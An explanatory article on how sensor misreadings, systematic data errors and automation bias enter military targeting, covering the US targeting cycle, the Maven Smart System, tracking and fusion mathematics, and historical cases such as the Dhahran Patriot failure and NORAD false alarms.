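# Automation Bias and the Computed Battlefield: How Sensor and System Errors Enter Targeting Decisions

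## How a target reaches the person who approves it

Targeting is the process of choosing what to attack and what to attack it with. Armed forces now do much of this work using the common operational picture, a computed display of where things on the battlefield are and what they probably are. Software assembles the display from satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted communications and databases, and newer systems also propose targets. A person still approves the strike but may know the target only from the display.

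Mistakes can enter this arrangement at several points. Sensor misinterpretation is a wrong conclusion that software or a person draws from a sensor's signal, whether or not the sensor worked properly. System bias is a repeatable error built into a system's data, records, categories or thresholds, such as an out-of-date entry in a target database that gives everyone who consults it the same wrong answer. Automation bias occurs when the people at the screen rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence.

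One strike can involve all of these, which makes blame hard to place. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 is an example. When a force strikes the wrong target, a person may have erred, the system may have erred, or people may have relied on the system to catch mistakes while its designers tolerated false alarms because they expected somebody to check. Any answer depends on who does what before a strike and which of those jobs software has taken over.

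### One building, from detection to assessment

In wartime, a long, low building at the edge of a town, with trucks coming and going at night, might become a target. Its route to an approved strike is easiest to trace in the United States, which publishes much of its targeting doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) describe a cycle of six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution and assessment. Staffs often work on several phases at once.

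The cycle starts before anyone notices the building. The joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, decides which kinds of target matter most, what counts as identification, and who may validate targets or approve the final list on the commander's behalf.

Then a satellite or drone records the trucks. An analyst spots them, or reviews a change that an algorithm has flagged between successive images. At this point the staff has only a detection, which intelligence officers have to turn into an identification. The Joint Chiefs distinguish a target's physical characteristics, such as location, size and the way it reflects heat or radar, from its functional characteristics, meaning what it does for the enemy. Sensors can register size and heat, but officers usually have to infer function, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*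 acknowledges that reaching a plausible conclusion about it "can often entail speculation". A photograph of the building shows a roof, a yard and some trucks, from which an analyst could infer either an ammunition depot or a furniture warehouse.

The analysts put their evidence into an electronic target folder. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* explains that the folder has to show, for example, that a building is an insurgent arms cache and not a general store full of civilians. Intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, then vet the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's (2016) target development standards also provide for expedited vetting, which has its own timeframe. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, which follows an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, reports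 that the intelligence directorate compiles "no strike" lists of places such as schools alongside its database of possible targets. These lists protect only the buildings that someone has entered on them.

If the building passes, a component commander (the head of the air, land or naval force) nominates it for the joint force's ranked target list. A specialist called a weaponeer matches a weapon to it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that the right weapon depends on whether planners want to put a building out of use for a while, wreck it for good, or destroy what is inside. Civil-affairs staff advise on civilians and protected sites. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the power, approves the strike. Planners then add the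 building to an air tasking order, which assigns a day's missions, and a flying unit plans and carries out the attack.

After an attack, analysts use new imagery and mission reports to judge whether it had the effect the commander wanted, and their findings inform the next round of targeting. A photograph will show that a roof has fallen in, but it may show very little about what was underneath.

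The many people who handle a building's file before the strike is approved are less separate as checks than they look. The weaponeer works out how to destroy a depot and the lawyer considers whether the law permits attacking one, but both rely on the target folder to identify the building as a depot. Unless someone goes back to the underlying evidence, an early misidentification can pass through every later step uncorrected.

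### Planned targets and sudden ones

How likely anyone is to go back depends partly on how much time there is. American doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for targets that staff identify early enough to include in a plan or an air tasking order, from dynamic targeting, for targets identified too late to include. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones. The imagined building is fixed, but it could be a deliberate target if analysts have watched it for months, or a dynamic one if the trucks arrived this morning.

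The air planning cycle for deliberate targets takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break this down into 12 hours for objectives and guidance, 24 for developing and nominating targets, 30 for choosing weapons and allocating aircraft, and six for writing and sending out the order, with some overlap and a gap before the first flights. Even when everything works, three or four days pass between guidance from higher headquarters and the strike. Staffs have done much of the nominating in spreadsheets and slides, which are hard to keep consistent, and they list mismatched versions as a danger in themselves to civilians and friendly troops. The slow process is therefore not especially careful, but it does leave time to reconsider a target.

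Dynamic targeting has no such slack, and commanders reserve only a few aircraft for it. One of the two researchers saw the delay exasperate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Franks wanted a couple of dozen known targets hit sooner than the cycle allowed. There were too many to treat as emergencies, and it was too late to swap them into the plan. A commander in that position has good reason to want software that shortens the cycle.

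*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by the campaign group Airwars, describes how haste might affect a review. An analyst has three minutes to examine the evidence that a man entering a disused community centre belongs to the enemy. The evidence includes machine-translated posts in a dialect the analyst cannot read. The analyst gets through part of the evidence, skips the rest and confirms the software's rating. Airwars wrote the story to make a point, and it is not evidence of how often such things happen. It illustrates how a review can formally take place without testing anything.

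### Software that advises and weapons that select

The software in that story is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, while decision-support systems can contribute to nearly all of it, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. However, the researchers regard the use of decision-support systems to set a campaign's overall goals as largely aspirational.

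Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that classes a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts the classification and acts on it. The safety of a decision-support system therefore depends on whether that person is able and inclined to disagree with it.

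A change of setting can turn a system that supports an operator's decision into an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun's example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system uses the same radar and missiles but engages by itself. Something similar may happen without a change of setting if the operator becomes what Blanchard and Bruun call a passive approver of the system's recommendations.

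Computerised aids to targeting are decades old. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe earlier generations that followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input, for instance to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and how they get from input to output is often hard to follow. The researchers are also wary of the word "support", because it implies that the software helps.

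### The Maven Smart System

The main current example is Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed its founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), in April 2017. The project began with the narrow task of applying computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Analysts had millions of hours of footage to get through, and the department said at the time that the project would focus first on 38 classes of object. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main contractor.

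The Maven Smart System, a platform that covers most of the steps from detection to strike, grew out of this. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax.

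*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives the fullest public description of the platform. Maven combines satellite imagery, drone video, several kinds of radar, signals intelligence and documents on a single map. CSIS, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that it had 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. People in the industry say the number has grown a good deal since. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such tools analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

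The trucks outside the imagined building would appear on the screen inside yellow boxes. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A yellow box marks what an algorithm has recognised. The algorithm's accuracy varies with conditions such as the weather, and an analyst is supposed to validate the label. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target and the system lists nearby aircraft or other means of attack, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Those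 transfers were slow and could introduce copying errors. They may also have given a second person a chance to look at the target, though nobody appears to have measured how often that led to a correction.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added to Maven later. CSIS, citing unpublished Palantir documents, lists tools for analysing uploaded files, setting up interactive assistants and building new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. The model has been Anthropic's Claude, and press reports describe its use through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. Claude may not remain in Maven, because the Pentagon required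 its suppliers to remove it after a dispute over limits on its use, and Anthropic went to court.

Defense One, also following Joshi, describes a smaller role for Claude. In its account, Claude helps coordinate Maven's other modules and makes them simpler for the operator to use, but does not itself recommend targets. Both descriptions may be true of different tasks, and the two roles are hard to separate anyway. If an analyst asks an assistant which buildings in a district have had unusual night traffic, the short list it returns already directs attention toward some buildings and away from others.

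The best-known figure about Maven is a staffing comparison from Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study based on interviews and attendance at one development exercise. She reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Later accounts date this differently, with Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco giving 2022 and CSIS the exercises of 2023–24. The comparison also sets exercises, which end with live fire at practice targets, against a real war. It covers manpower and output but gives no rate of wrong targets for either cell, so we cannot tell from it whether the additional people in the 2003 cell were moving data or catching mistakes. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but offers no error figures to support that.

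Probasco also reports that army leaders had a goal of making a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the geospatial agency's director, said in March 2026 that Maven can generate a thousand targeting recommendations an hour. Generating recommendations takes computing power, but the army's goal also requires a person's attention for each decision. If a cell of 20 reached that goal, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

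The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Stanley credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, an average of about 340 a day. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving every target. In the remarks Harper reports, neither Mazol nor Stanley said how many people looked at each target, or for how long.

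## The battlefield picture as a mathematical estimate

A reviewer looking at a target on the screen sees the result of a calculation, no matter how long they look. A truck's symbol on the battlefield picture represents an estimate of the truck's position, heading and type. Each part of that estimate has a margin of error, which the symbol may not show.

Software makes these estimates because there are far too many for people to make by hand. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operating Policy* names the Global Command and Control System-Joint as the Pentagon's official system for situational awareness and requires it to supply a timely and accurate picture. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports in *DISA C2 Upgrade Dramatically Expands Target Tracking* that version 6.1 raised the number of moving objects the system can track from thousands to nearly a million, including tanks, trains,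 ships and individual people. At one second each, a person would need more than eleven days to look at a million objects.

### From a signal to a detection

A radar sends out radio waves and records the strength of the echoes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford University textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), describes how software turns the echoes of a car's radar into a grid, with distance along one axis and speed toward or away from the radar along the other. A high value in one cell may mean that an object is at that distance, moving at that speed. It may also come from electrical noise, or from an echo that bounced off a wall on its way to the radar. A common way to decide is to count every value above a set threshold as a detection.

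Suppose, as an invented example, that readings from empty cells follow a bell curve centred on 0, and readings from cells containing a truck follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation (the typical size of a deviation from the average) of 1. A threshold of 2 misses 16 per cent of the trucks and sets off a false alarm in 2.3 per cent of the empty cells, or about 230 false alarms per sweep of a 10,000-cell grid. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts the false alarms to about 14 but misses half the trucks. Lowering it to 1 finds nearly all the trucks but sets off almost 1,600 false alarms.

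Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the right setting depends on which error does more harm. The crew of a ship under missile attack will accept many false alarms, but a staff looking for buildings to bomb should accept far fewer, unless it can rely on someone to remove them afterwards. An engineer or a commander has usually made this judgement before the operator starts work, and the operator cannot work it out from the detections alone.

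Combining repeated sweeps makes detection much more reliable. Gammelli and colleagues describe a common rule under which software confirms an object only after a set number of detections in the last few frames. With the threshold at 2, a rule of three detections in five sweeps would find 97 per cent of stationary trucks and leave about one false object in the whole grid. But this works only if the errors in one sweep are independent of those in the next. Random noise varies between sweeps, but a metal shed that reflects radar like a truck does so every time, so the rule will confirm it.

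### Predicting and correcting a track

A detection shows where a truck was at one moment, but a commander wants to know where it is now and where it is going. Software therefore maintains a track, a running estimate of one object's position, movement and identity. The standard method for updating a track is the Kalman filter, which alternates between prediction and correction.

The filter predicts by moving the last estimate forward in time, and it widens the margin of error because the truck may have braked or turned since then. Gammelli and colleagues advise engineers to assume constant velocity at first and to use a more complex model, which allows for turning or acceleration, only if the errors indicate that it would help. The filter then corrects the prediction by comparing it with a new measurement and calculating a position between the two, closer to whichever has the smaller variance.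 Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and a small one means a precise estimate.

Suppose the filter predicts that the truck is 1,000 m down a road, with a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 m). A sensor with a variance of 100 (10 m) reports a vehicle at 1,030 m. The filter first calculates how much weight the measurement deserves, then applies it:

weight = 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8

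new position = 1,000 + 0.8 × (1,030 − 1,000) = 1,024 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 400 = 80

The standard deviation is now about 9 m, lower than that of either the prediction or the sensor alone. The method is so widely used because it repeats this improvement at every update.

The reported position of 1,030 m appears only in the second line. The new variance depends only on the assumed precision of the prediction and the sensor, so a report of 1,001 m or 1,050 m would also have given a variance of 80.

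A report about a different vehicle would also shift the estimate and narrow its range. Suppose the truck is at 1,000 m, as the track shows, but the sensor's report came from a bakery van just up the road. The track moves to 1,024 m, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 1,006 to 1,042 m, which excludes the truck's actual position. The update has made an exactly right but fairly uncertain estimate wrong, while greatly reducing its calculated uncertainty.

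### Which report belongs to which track

Data association is the engineering term for matching reports to tracks. *State Estimation* (2026) describes it as trivial with one object and hardly any chance of a false report, and as probably most complicated with many objects to track, a problem that first arose with radar. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) treats matching amid stray echoes and missed detections as a central challenge. Gammelli and colleagues, discussing robots that map their surroundings, regard data association as the most fragile component of many systems and warn that one wrong match can corrupt the entire estimate.

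The software first rules out implausible matches, a step known as gating. It squares the gap between prediction and report and divides by their combined variance, which for the bakery van gives 30² ÷ 500, or 1.8. To keep 99 per cent of true matches, engineers would set the cut-off for a single measured distance at about 6.6. The van passes, as would any report within 58 m of the prediction. Gating cannot choose between two vehicles that are both close enough.

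The smaller variance may also make a mistake harder to undo. After the wrong update, it shrinks the gate to about 35 m on either side of the new position, before the software makes any allowance for movement. If the van drives off and the track follows it, reports from the real truck soon fall outside the gate, and the software may start a new track for them. If an analyst had labelled the original track as an enemy truck, that label is now on a bakery van, and the real truck appears as an unidentified vehicle.

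When several reports pass the gate, the simplest approach is to choose the set of pairings with the smallest total distance. Gammelli and colleagues consider this fast and effective in uncluttered scenes, but it commits the software to one answer even when another is nearly as good. In their example, the method may swap the identities of two pedestrians whose paths cross. Including each object's appearance in the comparison helps, especially with cameras, although appearance presumably wouldn't distinguish two trucks of the same model.

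Another approach is to use all the plausible reports, each weighted by the probability that it belongs to the track. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* explains how to calculate those probabilities, including the probability that the sensor missed the object and none of the reports belongs. If the truck's track had two equally likely reports, at 970 m and 1,030 m, and no chance of a missed detection, this method would leave the position at 1,000 m and raise the variance from 400 to 656, correctly reflecting the added uncertainty. However, the symbol would then sit midway between the two reports, where there may be no vehicle. *PKF* (2024) also notes that calculating the weights separately for each track can cause several tracks to become attached to the same object, so that a commander sees two enemy trucks where there is one. Joint methods, which work out the matches for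 all tracks together, reduce this risk but need more computation.

Software can also delay the decision by keeping several possible histories and discarding the unlikely ones as more reports come in. Gammelli and colleagues note that this can considerably improve tracking in crowded scenes. But a map with one symbol per object can show only one of those histories at a time, and someone may act on that history before the software has narrowed them to one.

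### From a track to a label

Even when a track's position is accurate, the object still has to be identified. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which the researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes two ways software picks out targets. It can look for technical signatures that match a known type of target, or for anything that departs from a baseline of normal activity. Holland Michel adds that when a system labels an object a "threat", it has only found that the object shares characteristics with earlier threats.

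Newer classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, attach a confidence score to each label. Gammelli and colleagues warn that these scores are often miscalibrated, so labels scored at 0.9 may be right much less than 90 per cent of the time. Engineers can rescale the scores against examples held out of training.

A threshold then turns the score into a category. In Airwars' story about the man at the community centre, the software rates residents from 1 to 10 and classifies everyone at 7 or above as a member of the opposing army. The man scores 7, so he receives the same classification as someone who scored 10.

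Even a detector with accurately measured error rates can mislead its users if what they are looking for is rare. Suppose a district contains 1,000 vehicles and buildings, of which 10 are military. The base rate, the share of observed objects that are of the kind sought, is 1 per cent. A detector finds 90 per cent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average, it flags 9 of the 10 military objects and 49.5 of the 990 others. Of these 58.5 flagged objects, 9 are military, so the probability that a flagged object is military is about 15 per cent.

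The detector's 90 per cent is the probability that it flags a military object, but the reviewer needs the probability that a flagged object is military. The two are easy to confuse. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, connects them. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds before the evidence by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the odds start at 1 to 99 and the multiplier is 90 ÷ 5 = 18, so the odds become 18 to 99. The Kalman filter's correction step is the same rule applied to positions with bell-shaped errors.

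The probability that a flag is correct therefore depends on the place and time. In a district where 100 of the 1,000 objects were military, two-thirds of the flagged objects would be military. In a district with only one military object, fewer than 2 per cent would be. The probability also falls over a campaign. If an air force destroys five of the original ten military objects and the other side does not replace them, the probability drops from 15 to about 8 per cent, even though the detector is unchanged.

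### Combining sources

Data fusion combines reports from several sensors or databases into one estimate. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of radar, which often measures distance well and sideways position less well, and cameras, which do the reverse. Together they can locate an object accurately in both directions. Fusion can also help identify an object. The ICRC report describes a radar that picks up an unfamiliar shape on a road and a camera that helps determine whether it is a truck, a person or a tank.

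Suppose a second detector, with the same error rates, also flags the object. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, the odds rise by another factor of 18, to 324 to 99, or about 77 per cent. But if both detectors analysed the same image and made the same mistakes, for example because of a shadow or roofline, the second flag leaves the odds unchanged.

| Evidence | Military objects flagged | Other objects flagged | Probability that a flagged object is military |
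|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Two independent detectors that agree | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Two detectors that repeat each other's errors | 9 | 49.5 | 15%, though naive fusion reports 77% |

Fusion software that treats the two flags as independent will report 77 per cent in both cases. A third flag from the same image would raise the reported figure to 98 per cent, but the true figure would still be 15 per cent. Real sources are often only partly independent. Two different programs analysing one satellite photograph may make some different mistakes, but both depend on its shadows, its angle and the time it was taken.

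The same double counting can affect position estimates. Two independent reports, each with a variance of 100, combine into an estimate with a variance of 50. If the second report is a copy of the first, the variance should remain 100. Gammelli and colleagues recommend a cautious method called covariance intersection when it is unknown how much information two estimates share. For two equally precise reports, it leaves the variance at 100, which wastes information if the reports were independent but avoids false confidence if they were not.

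Armed forces have particular reason to worry about counting the same observation more than once, because their picture passes through several levels of command. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008) covers reporting by regional commands, the armed services and defence agencies. Their *Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (2012) requires each joint task force to maintain its own picture in support of the wider one. A single drone video might reach headquarters as a track from the task force, a paragraph in an intelligence report and a symbol on an ally's map. Unless the software or an analyst traces all three back to the drone, they will look like separate observations.

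By that stage it may also be too late to correct the original mistake. Gammelli and colleagues point out that systems which exchange finished detections or tracks need little bandwidth, but leave fewer opportunities to recover evidence the detector missed. For example, a headquarters that receives only a track labelled "truck" cannot re-examine the original pixels.

Adding sensors to a fused picture may reduce its calculated variance while its real error grows. In the textbook's formulas, every additional independent measurement reduces the variance, whereas the ICRC report warns that fusing sources with different inaccuracies can increase the total uncertainty. The formulas hold if the sensors have the stated precision, their errors are independent and their reports concern the same object. Each additional sensor makes it more likely that one of these assumptions is false. According to Gammelli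 and colleagues, an error of a thousandth of a radian in a sensor's direction can become a metre of error at long range.

### What the screen leaves out

A symbol usually marks a single point, even when the software has calculated an area in which the object might be. Holland Michel, citing Human Rights Watch, reports that early in the 2003 Iraq war, the GPS coordinates American forces often used to locate targets were accurate only to within a radius of 100 m. In a town, an area that size can include dozens of homes. A map could show the area as a circle, but uncertainty about an object's identity or speed needs some other sign. The ICRC report finds no generally accepted standard for conveying these kinds of uncertainty, let alone their combined effect.

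The age of the information is just as easy to overlook. When a truck drives under trees and the reports stop, tracking software normally keeps updating the track for a while by prediction alone. At 15 metres a second, the symbol will have moved 900 metres after a minute, though the truck may have stopped as soon as it reached the trees. The software widens its margin of error throughout, but unless the display marks the track as unobserved, a sensor will still appear to be following the truck.

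Reports can also arrive late. Gammelli and colleagues stress that software must apply each measurement to the moment when the sensor took it, and they show that a delay of even 30 milliseconds biases an estimate if the software uses the arrival time instead. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second travels 7.5 metres in that time, and 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds. Related timing errors have led to deaths in air defence.

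A symbol seldom shows how many separate observations it is based on, so an analyst may mistake three matching labels for three independent pieces of evidence. Gammelli and colleagues recommend that systems include margins of error and measurement times in each report. A record of which sensor first produced the information would also help. But a map that displayed all of this for thousands of objects would be unreadable. Designers have to leave most of it out, so it matters whether a reviewer can quickly call it up for the one object that somebody proposes to attack.

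Adding detail to the symbols on the map does not reveal what the sensors never detected. Holland Michel points out that if a sensor cannot detect hidden objects, their absence from its data does not prove that they aren't there. An empty area on the map may mean that a drone searched it and found nobody, that no drone has been there, or that everyone is indoors. Friendly units can report their own positions to the system, but civilians such as a family asleep in a building do not.

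### Tracks, records and forecasts

The same map may combine live tracks, entries from a target database, and predictions of an attack's effects. These can look equally reliable on the screen, but they have different kinds of errors.

New measurements regularly correct a live track. If the track's predictions keep missing the measurements by more than its variance allows, engineers can tell that a sensor, a clock or an assumption is at fault, and Gammelli and colleagues recommend monitoring for this. However, the check will not detect a track that has switched from the truck to the bakery van, because the track will fit the van's movements very well and its errors will look normal.

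A standing target record, such as a database entry that identifies a building as an ammunition depot, stays the same until somebody changes it. The Kalman filter increases a track's uncertainty for every second without a measurement, but an ordinary database entry looks the same after ten years as it did on the first day. Records can also fail to reach the people who need them. According to the ICRC report, a failure to load a list of protected sites into an American aircraft's system contributed to the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

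In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a US Naval Postgraduate School study, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) observe that most effort had gone into collecting and fusing data to understand the present situation. They call using that data to predict the consequences of military action "a new frontier". Some forecasts predict what the enemy will do, such as which of two roads a convoy will take. Others estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, and these may leave out passers-by.

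No sensor can check a forecast of civilian harm before the commander has to decide. The forecast can be tested only by carrying out the strike, when it is too late to protect the people inside. It also depends on the other two kinds of information. If the database lists a school as a depot, a program may correctly estimate how many people would be in a depot at ten in the morning and so wrongly predict that the building will be almost empty.

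## Sensor misinterpretation: wrong readings without an enemy's help

Many errors in the battlefield picture start with a sensor's signal and involve no enemy deception. The sensor may be faulty, or it may work properly but pick up a signal that fits more than one kind of object. Software may draw the wrong conclusion from a good signal, or a person may misread a correct display. Investigators need to know which of these happened because each requires a different repair. Retraining the crew, for example, won't fix a rounding error in the software.

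### Finding where a reading went wrong

A faulty or obstructed sensor is fairly easy to identify afterwards if somebody kept the raw recording. Katrina Manson, interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), said that spray on the lens could stop recognition software on small drone boats from following a ship. Anyone who watched the footage would see the spray.

An ambiguous signal leaves no such trace, because the sensor records it accurately. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object falling from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. A White House memo published by the National Security Archive (1979) describes a similar "high confidence" report from another radar. The object was a piece of space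 debris that the radar had tracked accurately, and the confidence applied to the track rather than to the object's identity.

The satellites that watched for Soviet missiles could also mistake natural events for launches, because they looked for the heat of a rocket motor and some events in the atmosphere and on the ground resemble it. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 conferences in 1979 at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America, or one every four or five days. Making the system less sensitive would have reduced the number of conferences but risked missing a launch.

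Manson's example of a misread display comes from Afghanistan in 2001. American troops were calling in a strike with a device that ran out of battery. When it came back on, its coordinates had reset from the enemy's position to its own, and the missile hit the Americans. The device was correctly showing its own position, but the troops took it for the enemy's. One could also blame the designers for letting the two look alike.

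To locate an error, investigators compare the raw signal, the software's calculations, the display and the operator's actions. The error entered between the last correct record and the first wrong one. In June 1980, for example, screens at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers, falsely showed missiles approaching. The data came from the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning centre, but NORAD's own staff saw no missiles, and the sensors that reported directly to SAC detected none. The fault therefore had to lie between NORAD's analysis and SAC's screens.

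Hart and Goldwater explain that NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip had changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff could not see the change. Engineers ran the system in the same configuration again, and three days later the false attack reappeared. Some doubt about the chip remained, however. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) cites Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

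### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the nearby air base did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traces the failure to the way the software calculated time.

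The Patriot's radar began by searching a wide area. When it found an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the software predicted where the object would appear next. The system then processed echoes only from that area, called the range gate. Finding the object inside the gate confirmed that it was a Scud.

The prediction used the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The computer stored time as a whole number of tenths of a second since it was last switched on, and converted this to seconds by multiplying by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer had only 24 bits to store it in and cut off the remaining digits, losing about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth it counted. In 100 hours it counted 3.6 million tenths, and the total error was about a third of a second.

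A Scud covers several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated how far the gate would shift away from the missile:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, said that the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. This happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its gate had shifted by about two and a half times its width.

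The crew had little chance of noticing the error. The gate filtered out echoes from elsewhere, so the software discarded the evidence that would have exposed its mistake. It would have handled an unconfirmed Scud in the same way as a false detection. GAO does not state what the crew saw, but *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), an internet post summarising an *Aviation Week* article, reported that the system never displayed the Scud to them. That article attributed the failure to the missile's unusual speed, but GAO's explanation is better supported because its investigators examined the programs and checked the key calculations.

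The people in charge of the software had more information than the crew. Two weeks before the attack, they learned from Israeli data that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so they could have worked out the 20-hour limit with one multiplication. They did not, because they assumed other users were not running the system for eight hours or more at a time. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock and taken at most 90 seconds. Corrected software, released on 16 February, reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack.

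The Israelis had this data because they attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

The Patriot's designers expected it to fight aircraft at up to twice the speed of sound and to stay in one place for only a few hours. In Saudi Arabia it faced missiles at about five times the speed of sound and stayed in place for days. The rounding error would have done much less harm under the conditions the designers expected.

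### A simulated attack on a real display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America. There were no missiles, and no sensor had reported any. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, and its simulated attack appeared on the screens staff normally used to monitor real events. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded Brown's explanation for the president, in which Brown wrote that the staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false and properly began the procedures for a mass attack. The system was designed to send such warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

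Officers began to find inconsistencies within about a minute. The early-warning satellites were working normally but had detected none of the launches shown on NORAD's display. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles. According to Brown, officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment at eight minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him.

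The satellites and radars provided a strong check because they relied on different physical effects. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites detected the heat of a burning motor, while the radars tracked the missile itself. The satellites and one of the main radars also sent their data directly to the major command posts, as well as through NORAD. Officers elsewhere could therefore compare NORAD's processed picture with reports that had not passed through its computers, whereas another screen showing NORAD's output would only have repeated the simulation.

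An absence of detections usually proves little, but working satellites would almost certainly have registered some of the 200 launches in a real attack. Staff deciding whether a building is an ammunition depot seldom have a comparable test. If drone footage shows no ammunition, the building may be an ordinary warehouse, or the ammunition may be indoors.

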